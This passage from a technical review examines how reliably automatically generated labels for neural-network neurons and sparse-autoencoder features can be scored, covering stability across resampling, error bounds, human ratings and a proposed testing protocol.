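The same label can score well on some measures and badly on others. One feature, labeled "belt", responded to the idiom of having something "under one's belt". The label scored well on responsiveness and purity because the texts that activated the feature contained the word "belt". It scored badly on clarity because new texts about belts hardly activated the feature.

Puri and colleagues then varied the explainer's input for SAE features of Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model. GPT-4o mini evaluated the labels. The table gives the averages before and after each change.

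| Change | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activating words in brackets → every word with its activation as a number | 0.57 → 0.59 | 0.78 → 0.80 | 0.69 → 0.72 |
| No worked examples in the instruction → 20 | 0.53 → 0.61 | 0.76 → 0.81 | 0.70 → 0.73 |
| 5 activating texts → 50 | 0.56 → 0.60 | 0.77 → 0.79 | 0.67 → 0.71 |
| Llama-3.2-3B as explainer → GPT-4o | 0.51 → 0.61 | 0.73 → 0.80 | 0.61 → 0.73 |

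More examples and a larger explainer helped, but the first three changes had only small effects. The first result also contradicts earlier work by Choi and colleagues, who got better results with marked words than with numbers. The best format may therefore depend on the rest of the method.

Such choices can matter more in combination. Labels for the same SAE from Neuronpedia, a public directory of features, scored 0.43 on clarity and 0.60 on purity, while Puri and colleagues' own labels scored 0.57 and 0.69. The researchers describe the differences between the two methods as minor, mainly the instruction and the preparation of the texts. However, they had used FADE to improve their instruction, which probably gave their labels an advantage on FADE's measures.

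The choice of texts given to the explainer also affects how broad the label is. According to Puri and colleagues' summary, Paulo and colleagues found that using only the texts with the highest activations gave concise labels that missed part of what the feature does. A random selection from a wider range gave labels that covered more of it.

An explainer can also learn naming habits in training. Choi and colleagues trained one on the labels with the highest simulation scores. Many of its labels scored well on simulation but had low purity in FADE. Keeping only the 10% of features with the best simulation scores barely improved clarity and responsiveness, and lowered purity.

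All these results are averages over many features. An average can rise from 0.57 to 0.59 because every label improved slightly, or because half improved while the other half got worse.

### How stable the scores are

Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, followed individual features instead. They used SAEs for two language models, Pythia-160M and the roughly 50 times larger Apertus-8B, and scored up to 267 features in each test. Gemini Flash was always the scorer. They changed one thing at a time:

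- the corpus, which was the Pile (a mixed collection), C4 (web pages), Wikipedia or program code;
- the draw, meaning which ten texts they picked at random from the 100 that activate the feature most, with five draws in all;
- the explainer, either Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini;
- the wording, by having Gemini Flash paraphrase each label three times.

They measured stability with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

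ICC = (variance between features) / (variance between features + variance within features)

The variance between features is large if some features reliably score higher than others. The variance within features is large if the same feature's score changes from one condition to the next. If the variance between features is 0.03 and the variance within features is 0.01, the ICC is 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.01) = 0.75. Van der Ben and colleagues count 0.75 as good and anything below 0.5 as poor. An ICC estimate can fall slightly below zero when two scores of the same feature are no more alike than scores of different features.

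The first number in each cell is for Pythia and the second for Apertus.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

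Paraphrasing a label hardly affects its simulation and detection scores, so these seem to depend more on what the label means than on its exact words. When GPT-4o mini paraphrased the labels for Pythia, the ICC stayed about as high as before for simulation (0.80) and detection (0.87), but fell from 0.65 to 0.46 for purity. The same model wrote and scored the paraphrases, which may have made the results look better.

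Fuzzing is unreliable even when only the wording changes. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that it responds to surface wording instead of meaning. A simpler explanation may be that most labels score close to chance. The average fuzzing score was between 0.51 and 0.57 in nearly every condition, and guessing gives 0.5. If so, there is little real difference in score between features, and even a little noise makes the ICC low.

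The draw had the most striking effect. For one Pythia feature, all five draws produced a label about algebraic equations, and three of the labels are identical as printed: "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions". Those three had simulation scores of 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01. Because the labels were the same, van der Ben and colleagues attribute the difference to the texts used for scoring. The detection score was 0.65 in all five draws, but this may make detection look more precise than it is. The score is based on yes-or-no answers about ten activating and ten random texts, so it can only change in steps of 0.05.

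Part of the draw effect looks systematic. Averaged over all Pythia features, simulation scores for the five draws were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12. For Apertus, they were 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13. If each feature's texts had been drawn independently, the averages over so many features should have been almost equal, with no reason to expect the same pattern in two different models. Something about each draw must have raised or lowered the scores of most features together.

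Such a shared shift lowers the ICC even when it doesn't change which features score best. But removing the shift would raise the ICC for simulation only to about 0.12 for Pythia and 0.04 for Apertus, by a rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations. The ten features with the highest simulation scores in one draw also overlapped with the top ten in another no more than expected by chance. Someone who picks the "most interpretable" features from a single draw would therefore probably choose different ones from another draw.

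A change of corpus is harder to judge, because a feature may really respond to different things in Wikipedia articles and in program code. One Apertus feature got these labels:

| Corpus | Label | Simulation score |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile | headings, titles or introductory sections | 0.68 |
| C4 | physical properties, processes or characteristics of objects | 0.77 |
| Wikipedia | attribution of statements, observations or beliefs | 0.82 |
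| Program code | assembly language code | 0.82 |

Van der Ben and colleagues present this feature as an example of stability because its scores are similar, and suggest that the labels describe the same underlying feature in different ways. But a reader would expect something different from each of the four labels. Each may fit the texts that the explainer saw, but the scores are too similar to show which label is best for the feature as a whole. Scores can therefore vary widely when the label is unchanged and stay similar when the labels are very different.

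The experiment does not show how many features changed their label in a meaningful way. Van der Ben and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between labels and describe it as high throughout. On Pythia it averaged 0.94 between paraphrases, 0.89 between draws, 0.85 between explainers and 0.84 between corpora. But the four labels in the table above also average 0.84 with one another, so many labels could differ in meaning between two explainers despite an average similarity of 0.85.

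Detection scores were fairly stable by the ICC when the explainer changed. On Pythia, however, only one feature ranked in the top ten by detection score under both explainers. Between paraphrases, about nine of the ten stayed the same. Detection scores move in large steps, so many features tie, and some of the top ten may have been chosen almost arbitrarily.

Label length can also matter. Limiting both explainers to ten words lowered simulation and detection scores on Apertus but made little difference on Pythia. Together, these choices affected scores more than the type of SAE did, which explained at most about 15% of the variance in any score and usually under 4%. If two papers report different scores for two SAEs, the difference may come from how they produced and scored the labels.

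### The same meaning in other words and languages

A label that fits the texts it was written from may still fail on other texts with the same meaning. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested this with 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian, each with a reworded version. Serbian uses both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and software can convert one into the other letter by letter, so the Latin and Cyrillic versions of a sentence have exactly the same words.

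The features came from Gemma-3-27B, a larger Google model. Their labels were written by Claude Sonnet and taken from Neuronpedia. For each sentence, Karne selected features whose labels described content, such as "diseases and conditions", and that were active on both the English original and the reworded Russian version. If the label is right, the feature should also be active on the other versions. The table shows how often the feature was inactive on them, in the earliest and latest layers with labels.

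| Version of the sentence | Inactive, layer 16 (%) | Inactive, layer 53 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English, reworded | 14.8 | 7.3 |
| Russian, original | 16.6 | 15.4 |
| Serbian, Latin alphabet | 20.8 | 25.6 |
| Serbian, Cyrillic alphabet | 21.3 | 34.6 |

In the late layer, features failed on Serbian about four times as often as on reworded English. The gap between the alphabets can't come from meaning or word choice. Karne suggests that features work worse on forms that are rare in training data, and Serbian Cyrillic is probably the rarest of the four.

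The selection exaggerates the gap between languages, because every feature had already responded to English and Russian versions of the same sentence. Karne also counted a feature as active only if it was active on the last token of the sentence, so some failures on reworded English may mean only that the concept had moved earlier in the sentence. Neither problem favours one Serbian alphabet over the other.

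This experiment tests how the features behave, not how the labels were chosen. Labels from Gemini Flash Lite gave nearly the same results, and the two explainers often produced similar labels, such as "political leaders" and "political leaders or figures". Their agreement did not reveal that the feature with these labels had failed to activate on a Serbian Cyrillic sentence about a political leader.

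Puri and colleagues describe a naming habit that could hide such limits. An explainer may label a feature that responds to a concept in English with the concept alone, but add the language if the feature responds to it in, say, French. A free-text label could state the limit in both cases, but only if the explainer saw texts in several languages, as Karne recommends.

### Faults that appear only between features

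Some faults can't be seen by looking at a single label. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for inspecting 16,384 SAE features of Gemma-2-9b, each with labels from three explainers. One feature responded to words that begin with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford". Another responded only to "state". Each label described its feature well, but someone reading the first feature's label would wrongly expect "state" to activate that feature. An expert noticed the exception only when the tool showed the two features side by side.

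The usual scores are unlikely to reveal this mistake. Detection compares activating texts with random ones, and few random texts contain the word the label wrongly includes. A scorer also given texts containing "state" could find the mistake, but the researcher would first have to know to test that word. Such pairs appear to be rare. The three experts who used the tool ended up with between 18 and 57 features in this category.

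The tool also groups similar phrases from the three explainers, on the assumption that a shared phrase is more likely to be right. The experts found this helpful, but it could mislead them. For one feature, an expert who could see no pattern in the texts considered the phrase "careful examination of records", which the tool had presented as shared by the explainers. The expert then reread the texts, found several that did not match, and rejected the labels. The explainers may produce the same wrong label because they have learned similar biases.

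According to the experts' results, 45% to 51% of the features had good labels, and 43% to 46% responded to texts with no recognisable pattern. A better explainer would not help with the second group, because there is nothing coherent to name. These percentages are rough because each expert assigned a final category to only 85 to 106 features by hand, and a classifier extended those judgments to the rest.

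Kim and colleagues checked the results against 233 features that one of them had categorised with help from Claude Opus 4.8. They averaged the F1 score over the categories, so perfect agreement would score 1. The experts' judgments scored between 0.60 and 0.65, and the classifier's between 0.23 and 0.29. Even people who look carefully at the texts often disagree about whether a label is good.

### Fixed names and agreement

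If free text makes labels hard to compare, researchers can go back to a fixed list. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a fixed list improves agreement in the related task of having language models explain their own decisions. In one test, a model recommended a financial advisor for a client described by 18 facts, such as age and income. In the other, it judged how risky a request to a chatbot was, using eight types of risk. Each time, it named the three factors that had influenced it most.

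The researchers asked the model the same question repeatedly and measured what share of the three positions had different text the next time. When the model chose its own names, 92.9% of the positions changed in the first test and 85.8% in the second. When it had to choose from a fixed list, only 23.5% and 24.0% changed.

Much of this improvement may only reflect how answers are compared. With free text, "age" and "the client's age" count as different answers, while a fixed list rules out such paraphrases. Pawar and colleagues say that more reproducible answers are not evidence that the named factors influenced the decision.

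To test that, they changed one factor at a time and recorded how often the decision changed. In 57.6% of the advisor recommendations, at least one factor that the model had not named had more influence than the weakest of the three it had named. For risky requests the figure was 25.8%, but there were far fewer unnamed factors in those cases. In both tasks, the models chose from the fixed list.

These numbers are for explanations of decisions and may differ for neurons, but a fixed list can produce the same kind of agreement for neurons too. With only eight diagnoses to choose from, two runs could easily agree on a disease name for the skin-image feature that responds to hair. Two free-text labels for that feature could both be right but worded differently, and a simple count would record a disagreement.

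## How can a label be tested for stability and truth?

A researcher can test whether a label is stable by labelling the same neuron many times with slightly different probe images and counting how often each label comes up. Even a very stable label can describe the neuron badly, so testing whether it is true requires new images and a way of judging them that does not repeat the labelling method's mistakes.

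### Labelling the same neuron 100 times

Yan and colleagues measure stability with the bootstrap. From a probe set of N images, they draw N images at random, putting each one back before the next draw. Some images appear several times in the new set, and about 37% do not appear at all. They label the neuron using the new set and repeat the process 100 times. The neuron's top-activating images change from run to run.

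They tried this with CLIP-Dissect and Network Dissection on three image networks: a ResNet-50, a ViT-B/16 (a vision transformer) and a ConvNeXt (a newer convolutional network). The table gives averages over neurons.

| Network | Method | Runs with the commonest label (%) | Labels needed to cover 90% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | CLIP-Dissect | 66.9 | 3.11 |
| ResNet-50 | Network Dissection | 79.2 | 2.08 |
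| ViT-B/16 | CLIP-Dissect | 51.2 | 5.93 |
| ViT-B/16 | Network Dissection | 91.3 | 1.34 |
| ConvNeXt | CLIP-Dissect | 53.7 | 5.61 |
| ConvNeXt | Network Dissection | 27.8 | 6.99 |

On two of the three networks, CLIP-Dissect's most common label came up in only about half of the runs. Yan and colleagues suggest that Network Dissection may be more stable because it uses information about where in the image a neuron activates. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Network Dissection also uses this information when labeling the ConvNeXt.

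These percentages count exact matches, so a switch between "sofa" and "couch" counts as a disagreement.

Network Dissection's labels for the ViT-B/16 were stable but matched the neurons poorly. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, correlated neurons' activations with SigLIP's scores for their labels. The average correlation was 0.03 for Network Dissection and 0.18 for CLIP-Dissect on a ViT-B/16, and 0.12 and 0.19 on a ResNet-50. In both networks, the more stable method had the less faithful labels, though the comparison is rough because this paper and the one that measured stability used somewhat different set-ups. Oikarinen and colleagues think that Broden lacks the words these neurons need, such as animal species. A list without the right word may make labels more stable if one poor candidate always beats the others.

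The bootstrap also tests only a mild change in the images, since every run draws on the same collection. The number of images can also change a label. With four probe sets of between 100 and 50,000 images, CLIP-Dissect labelled the same neuron "merchandising" once, "slogan" once and "signage" twice.

### How far off a score can be

Yan and colleagues also calculate how far a label's score on the probe images can be from its score on all images of the same kind. Their simplest case is accuracy, the share of images on which the neuron and the label agree, when each is either present or absent. For one label and N images, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

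error ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / (2N) )

A labelling method picks the best of many candidates, so the limit has to hold for all of them at once. If each of the |C| candidates has at most a δ/|C| chance of exceeding the limit, the chance that any of them does is at most δ. The limit for the whole list is therefore

error ≤ √( ln(2|C|/δ) / (2N) )

With 50,000 images and 95% confidence, this limit is 0.0104 for Broden's 1,198 concepts and 0.0117 for 20,000 words. The second list is 17 times as long, but the limit is only 12% larger because it depends on the logarithm of the number of words. The chosen label's true score is within twice the limit of the best true score on the list, since the probe images can overstate the chosen label's score by up to the limit and understate the best label's score by the same amount.

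Even a small error in accuracy can be too large to tell a good label from a bad one. Suppose a neuron is active on 5% of images and a concept appears in one image per thousand. The label's accuracy is 94.9% if the two never coincide and 95.1% if the neuron is active on every image that shows the concept. The worst and best possible labels for a concept this rare therefore differ in accuracy by 0.002, far less than the error limit of 0.0117.

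AUROC (the AUC of earlier sections) separates rare concepts much better, but its limit depends on ρ, the share of images that show the concept:

error ≤ √( ln(2|C|/δ) / (2ρ(1 − ρ)N) )

For a concept that appears in one image per thousand, the limit on the score's error is about 0.37 with a list of 20,000 words. Guessing already scores 0.5, so an error that large makes the score almost useless as a guarantee. Cutting the list to 1,198 words would lower the limit only to 0.33, but if the concept appeared in one image in ten, the limit with 20,000 words would be 0.04. For rare concepts, finding more images that show them therefore helps far more than shortening the list.

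For intersection over union, only images that activate the neuron or show the concept count towards the sample size. With 2,500 such images and a vocabulary of 20,000 words, the error limit is about 0.05. All these limits are for the worst case, and typical errors are smaller.

The guarantee requires probe images drawn at random from the population the researcher cares about. Yan and colleagues also require a score between 0 and 1, which excludes CLIP-Dissect's usual score, SoftWPMI. They derived no formula for the related WPMI, but in their simulations its error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√N, as it did for the other scores.

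The guarantee also takes the concept function c as given, and in a CLIP-based method c depends on the template. If a template makes CLIP encode the wrong sense of "crane", the score can be very precise and still measure the wrong concept.

### Label sets and near-synonyms

When the runs disagree, Yan and colleagues report a set of labels instead of one. They add labels to the set, from most to least common, until it accounts for at least 95 of the 100 runs. Suppose the runs gave "signage" 60 times, "slogan" 25 times, "merchandising" 11 times and "poster" 4 times. The set would contain the first three, which account for 96 runs.

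They prove a lower limit on the probability that such a set contains the right label, although the paper's main text and appendix give different formulas for it. A label outside the set can have won at most five of the 100 runs, so if the right label is likely to win more than five, it is probably in the set. For example, if the right label had a 10% chance of winning each run and the runs were independent, it would win more than five about 94% of the time.

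The runs all reuse the same images, so they are not independent samples of the world. If most of the cartons in a probe set contain cats, the same will be true in nearly every resampled set, and "cat" may be the top label every time.

The proof also requires the right label to be on the list. If it is missing, as "hair" was from the list of eight skin diagnoses, a small set means only that the runs agree on wrong answers.

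The remaining condition is a clear winner. The right label's true score must exceed every other candidate's by some margin Δ. With accuracy as the score, the limits above give a chance of picking the wrong label in one run of at most

p = 2|C| × exp(−NΔ² / 2)

With 20,000 words and a margin of 0.01, bringing p down to 5% takes about 270,000 images. If the list contains both "sofa" and "couch" and their true scores differ by 0.001, it takes 27 million. With only 1,198 words on the list, it would still take almost 22 million. If the two words have exactly the same true score, no number of images can bring p down to 5%.

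The logarithm understates how much the vocabulary matters. Adding unrelated words barely changes the number of images needed, but adding one near-synonym of the right label can multiply it by a hundred, because the number depends on 1/Δ² and the near-synonym shrinks the margin Δ. If there is no clear winner, the proof no longer applies, even though both labels may be fine. Treating "sofa" and "couch" as one answer restores a useful margin, because that answer then has to beat only "armchair" and other words with a different meaning.

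### Generating pictures of the label

Like diffusion mean activation (DMA), CoSy, from Kopf and colleagues, tests a label on generated pictures of it. It compares the neuron's activations on these pictures with those on a control set of ordinary photographs, using two scores. The AUC measures how reliably the generated pictures activate the neuron more than the control images do. The mean activation difference (MAD) measures the size of the difference:

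MAD = (mean on generated pictures − mean on control images) / (standard deviation on control images)

If the means are 5 and 1 and the standard deviation is 2, the MAD is 2.

Kopf and colleagues checked these scores on output neurons, whose true names are known. For a ResNet-18, the true names averaged an AUC of 0.98 and a MAD of 6.46, while randomly chosen class names averaged 0.47 and −0.11. This is good evidence that the test can reject an unrelated label, but weaker evidence that it can separate close alternatives, since a random class name is seldom close to the right one.

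The results also depend on the wording of the image generator's prompt. Kopf and colleagues compared five prompts. The most detailed one produced the pictures most similar to real photographs, and a poorly constructed one did worst. Close-up prompts worked well for ImageNet's objects, while general prompts such as "photo of" worked better for scenes.

Researchers still use CoSy, which Zaigrajew and colleagues describe in their 2026 paper. Scores in the scaled version that Dreyer and colleagues used depend on the candidate list, because the weakest and strongest candidates set the scale. If the weakest candidate produces an activation of 0, the strongest 5 and the chosen label 4, the label scores 0.8. Adding a candidate that produces an activation of 8 lowers that score to 0.5. Comparisons of two word lists should therefore use the same fixed scale for both.

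### Detecting labels that are too broad or too narrow

A score is useful only if it gets worse when the label does. Oikarinen and colleagues test this with two sanity checks, which start with the correct label for a neuron and a record of which images show the labeled concept. In the missing-labels check, they delete half of the positive marks at random to imitate a label that is too narrow. In the extra-labels check, they add as many false marks as there are true ones to imitate a label that is too broad.

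To pass, a score had to fall by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90% of neurons in both checks. The checks used real neurons from vision and language models as well as simulated ones. In a separate test, they used neurons with known concepts and measured how well each score ranked correct labels above wrong ones, with 1 being a perfect ranking. The table shows the results for real neurons.

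| Score | Reacts to missing marks (%) | Reacts to extra marks (%) | Ranking of known labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7 | 0.0 | 0.67 |
| Precision | 45.7 | 99.8 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy | 23.8 | 70.4 | 0.72 |
| AUC, as in CoSy | 52.8 | 100.0 | 0.76 |
| MAD | 59.8 | 99.3 | 0.70 |
| WPMI | 95.9 | 58.8 | 0.80 |
| Correlation, half top images and half random | 87.8 | 60.3 | 0.66 |
| Correlation, all images | 99.4 | 99.9 | 0.88 |
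| Cosine similarity | 99.5 | 99.3 | 0.87 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 95.6 | 99.5 | 0.84 |
| IoU | 93.6 | 99.8 | 0.81 |

The last four scores pass, and so does F1, which always ranks labels in the same order as IoU. Passing is only a minimum requirement. Cosine similarity, for example, passes, but Oikarinen and colleagues found that it is very sensitive to a neuron's average activation. Precision fails, although it ranks known labels almost as well as IoU.

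Most failures come from rare concepts. Suppose a neuron responds to exactly the ten images out of 10,000 that show its concept. Deleting five of the ten concept marks lowers accuracy from 1 to 0.9995, which is too small a change to count, but lowers IoU from 1 to 0.5. Accuracy is therefore one of the worst measures for detecting a bad label, although it has the tightest error limit in Yan and colleagues' analysis.

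CoSy's scores, like precision, have trouble detecting labels that are too narrow, such as "cat" for a neuron that responds to all pets. Some control images may also contain cats that nobody has marked. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend adding a test on real images, such as checking whether the label fits the images that activate the neuron.

Scores computed on a mix of a neuron's strongest inputs and random ones have the opposite problem and tend to favour broad labels. Tests of language-model features often sample inputs this way, and their scores can also vary greatly depending on which texts are drawn.

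### Activations on images without the label

Testing a neuron on real images can show how often it is active when its label does not apply. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (2024) measured this for the scene-recognition network that Dalal and colleagues had labelled. Neuron 43, labelled "central reservation", was active on nearly every picture of one, but also on 85.0% of pictures without one. Counting only activations above 40% of the neuron's maximum reduced that share to 19.7%. On a separate set of annotated photographs, the share was 14.9%.

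The paper treats such percentages as error margins. A neuron labelled "buffet" activated above 20% of its maximum on 12.4% of pictures without a buffet, so the paper concludes that using it to detect buffets would be wrong at most about 12.4% of the time. But 12.4% is the share of pictures without buffets that pass the threshold, not the share of detections that are wrong. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 pictures show a buffet and all 100 pass the threshold. About 1,225 of the other 9,900 will also pass, so 92% of the detections will be wrong. The margin also failed to hold on the separate photographs, where 25.8% of pictures without a buffet passed the threshold.

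The images used to test a label should not also be used to choose it. Otherwise, a candidate label can score best because it happens to fit those images, and testing it on the same images will then confirm it.

### Ratings by people

People can judge whether a label fits an image without using CLIP, but their ratings need a baseline. Oikarinen and Weng had three people rate, from 1 to 5, how well each CLIP-Dissect label matched the neuron's top ten images. These labels averaged 3.57, while random words from the candidate list, assigned to some neurons, averaged 2.61.

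Random words averaged 2.61 out of 5, but a random word should usually score close to 1, so the raters must have been careless or generous. CLIP-Dissect's average of 3.57 covers only about 40% of the distance from the random baseline to a perfect score: (3.57 − 2.61) / (5 − 2.61) = 0.40. Its labels are clearly better than random, but not as good as an average of 3.57 suggests.

These ratings also depend only on the top images, so they measure recall. Oikarinen and Weng looked at images further down the ranking. Images in the top 0.1% of activations tended to match the labels well, but those in the top 1% and 5% were often only slightly related to them.

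Oikarinen and colleagues asked people to mark which images matched a neuron's label, then estimated how well those marks correlated with the neuron's activations over the whole image collection. The raters were wrong about 13% of the time, which makes labels for rare concepts hard to test. If 50 of 50,000 images show a concept, one rater would correctly mark about 44 of them and wrongly mark about 6,500 others. Having three people rate every image would cost about $600 per label.

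Their solution is to show raters mainly the images that matter most to the correlation, based on the neuron's activations and SigLIP's estimates, and then reweight the answers to correct for this selection. They also account for how rare most concepts are. If a concept has a 1% chance of being in an image and two raters with a 13% error rate both say it is there, the probability rises only to 31%. With 90 images and two raters, the cost fell to 72 cents per label.

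### When similar models choose and judge a label

Suppose CLIP wrongly associates the word "slashdot" with all screenshots. It may then give that label to a neuron that responds to screenshots. If SigLIP makes the same mistake, it will give the label a high score on the images that activate the neuron. Testing the label on new images doesn't solve this problem, because both models will make the same mistake on new screenshots.

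The risk is greatest when one model does both jobs. Oikarinen and colleagues included a version of Linear Explanations that uses SigLIP to choose labels. They scored its labels first with SigLIP and then with human raters. Here are its results next to those of two methods that do not use SigLIP to choose labels:

| Network | Method | Correlation, judged by SigLIP | Correlation, judged by people |
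|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Linear Explanations | 0.241 | 0.178 |
| ResNet-50 | CLIP-Dissect | 0.190 | 0.150 |
| ResNet-50 | Describe-and-Dissect | 0.153 | 0.158 |
| ViT-B/16 | Linear Explanations | 0.297 | 0.151 |
| ViT-B/16 | CLIP-Dissect | 0.185 | 0.123 |
| ViT-B/16 | Describe-and-Dissect | 0.105 | 0.067 |

Linear Explanations came first with both SigLIP and human raters as judges, so sharing a model with the test does not fully explain its success. But with human raters, its lead over CLIP-Dissect shrank from 27% to 19% on the ResNet-50 and from 61% to 23% on the ViT-B/16. Random rating errors should lower all the scores by roughly the same proportion, so the smaller lead suggests that testing with SigLIP inflated the scores of labels selected with SigLIP. The human scores have standard errors of 0.011 to 0.018, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

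Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that the ranking of the methods was stable and that SigLIP is a reliable judge. This holds for the ViT-B/16. On the ResNet-50, however, Describe-and-Dissect moved from fourth to second of the five methods compared, although its score was close to CLIP-Dissect's.

The human results above combine the ratings without SigLIP's estimates. Using SigLIP's estimate as prior evidence about each image raises the score of Linear Explanations on the ViT-B/16 from 0.151 to 0.238. Including the estimate may improve accuracy when raters make many mistakes, but it brings back part of the circularity.

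Using a different model as the judge reduces the problem only if that model makes different mistakes. Bouanani and colleagues choose labels with a CLIP model and test them partly with SigLIP, a related model, and partly with generated pictures. Generated pictures are not fully independent of CLIP either, since Kopf and colleagues used CLIP to decide which generator and prompt produced the most realistic pictures.

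### A protocol for testing labels

A researcher could combine these tests to find out how much the labels from a fixed word list depend on the list, the template and the images:

1. Divide the images at random into one half for choosing labels and another for testing them. Pick 200 neurons at random.
2. Label the neurons with a standard word list, template and set of images.
3. Change one thing at a time: resample the images, use a different image collection, use another template, or use another word list. Return to the standard settings before each change.
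4. Merge synonyms after labelling, using groups fixed in advance, such as WordNet's synonym sets. Removing synonyms from the list beforehand could change CLIP-Dissect's scores for the remaining words. In a specialist field, an expert should check the groups.
5. For each change, report how many neurons kept exactly the same label and how many kept the same label or a synonym. For the rest, measure how similar the new label is in meaning to the old one.
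6. Have people mark which test images show each label, and correlate their answers with the neuron's activations. Do the same for labels swapped at random between neurons, as a baseline.

Swapped labels are a stricter baseline than random words. If a method labels most neurons "photography", its labels may easily beat random words, but swapping them between neurons will hardly change the score.

The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

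| Change | Same label (%) | Same label or synonym (%) | Correlation on test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100 | 100 | 0.15 |
| resampled images | 66 | 84 | 0.15 |
| another template | 68 | 86 | 0.15 |
| another word list | 35 | 58 | 0.11 |
| another image collection | 40 | 61 | 0.10 |
| labels swapped between neurons | – | – | 0.02 |

In this example, the new template changes about a third of the labels, but resampling the images changes about as many. Most neurons keep a label with the same meaning, and faithfulness does not fall. With 200 neurons, each percentage has a margin of error of up to 7 points, so the small difference between the template and resampling rows could be due to chance.

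The new word list does more damage, changing the meaning of 42% of the labels and making them less faithful on average. The researcher should check how many of the old labels are missing from the new list, because neurons with those labels could not have kept them.

The researcher should also count how many neurons got a better label and how many got a worse one, since the averages do not show this.

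The standard labels and the four changed sets make 1,000 neuron-label pairs. At 72 cents per pair, human ratings would cost at most $720, since a label that stays the same needs rating only once. The test also takes little computing time. With 20,000 words, resampling took Yan and colleagues about six minutes on top of the time needed to compute the activations.
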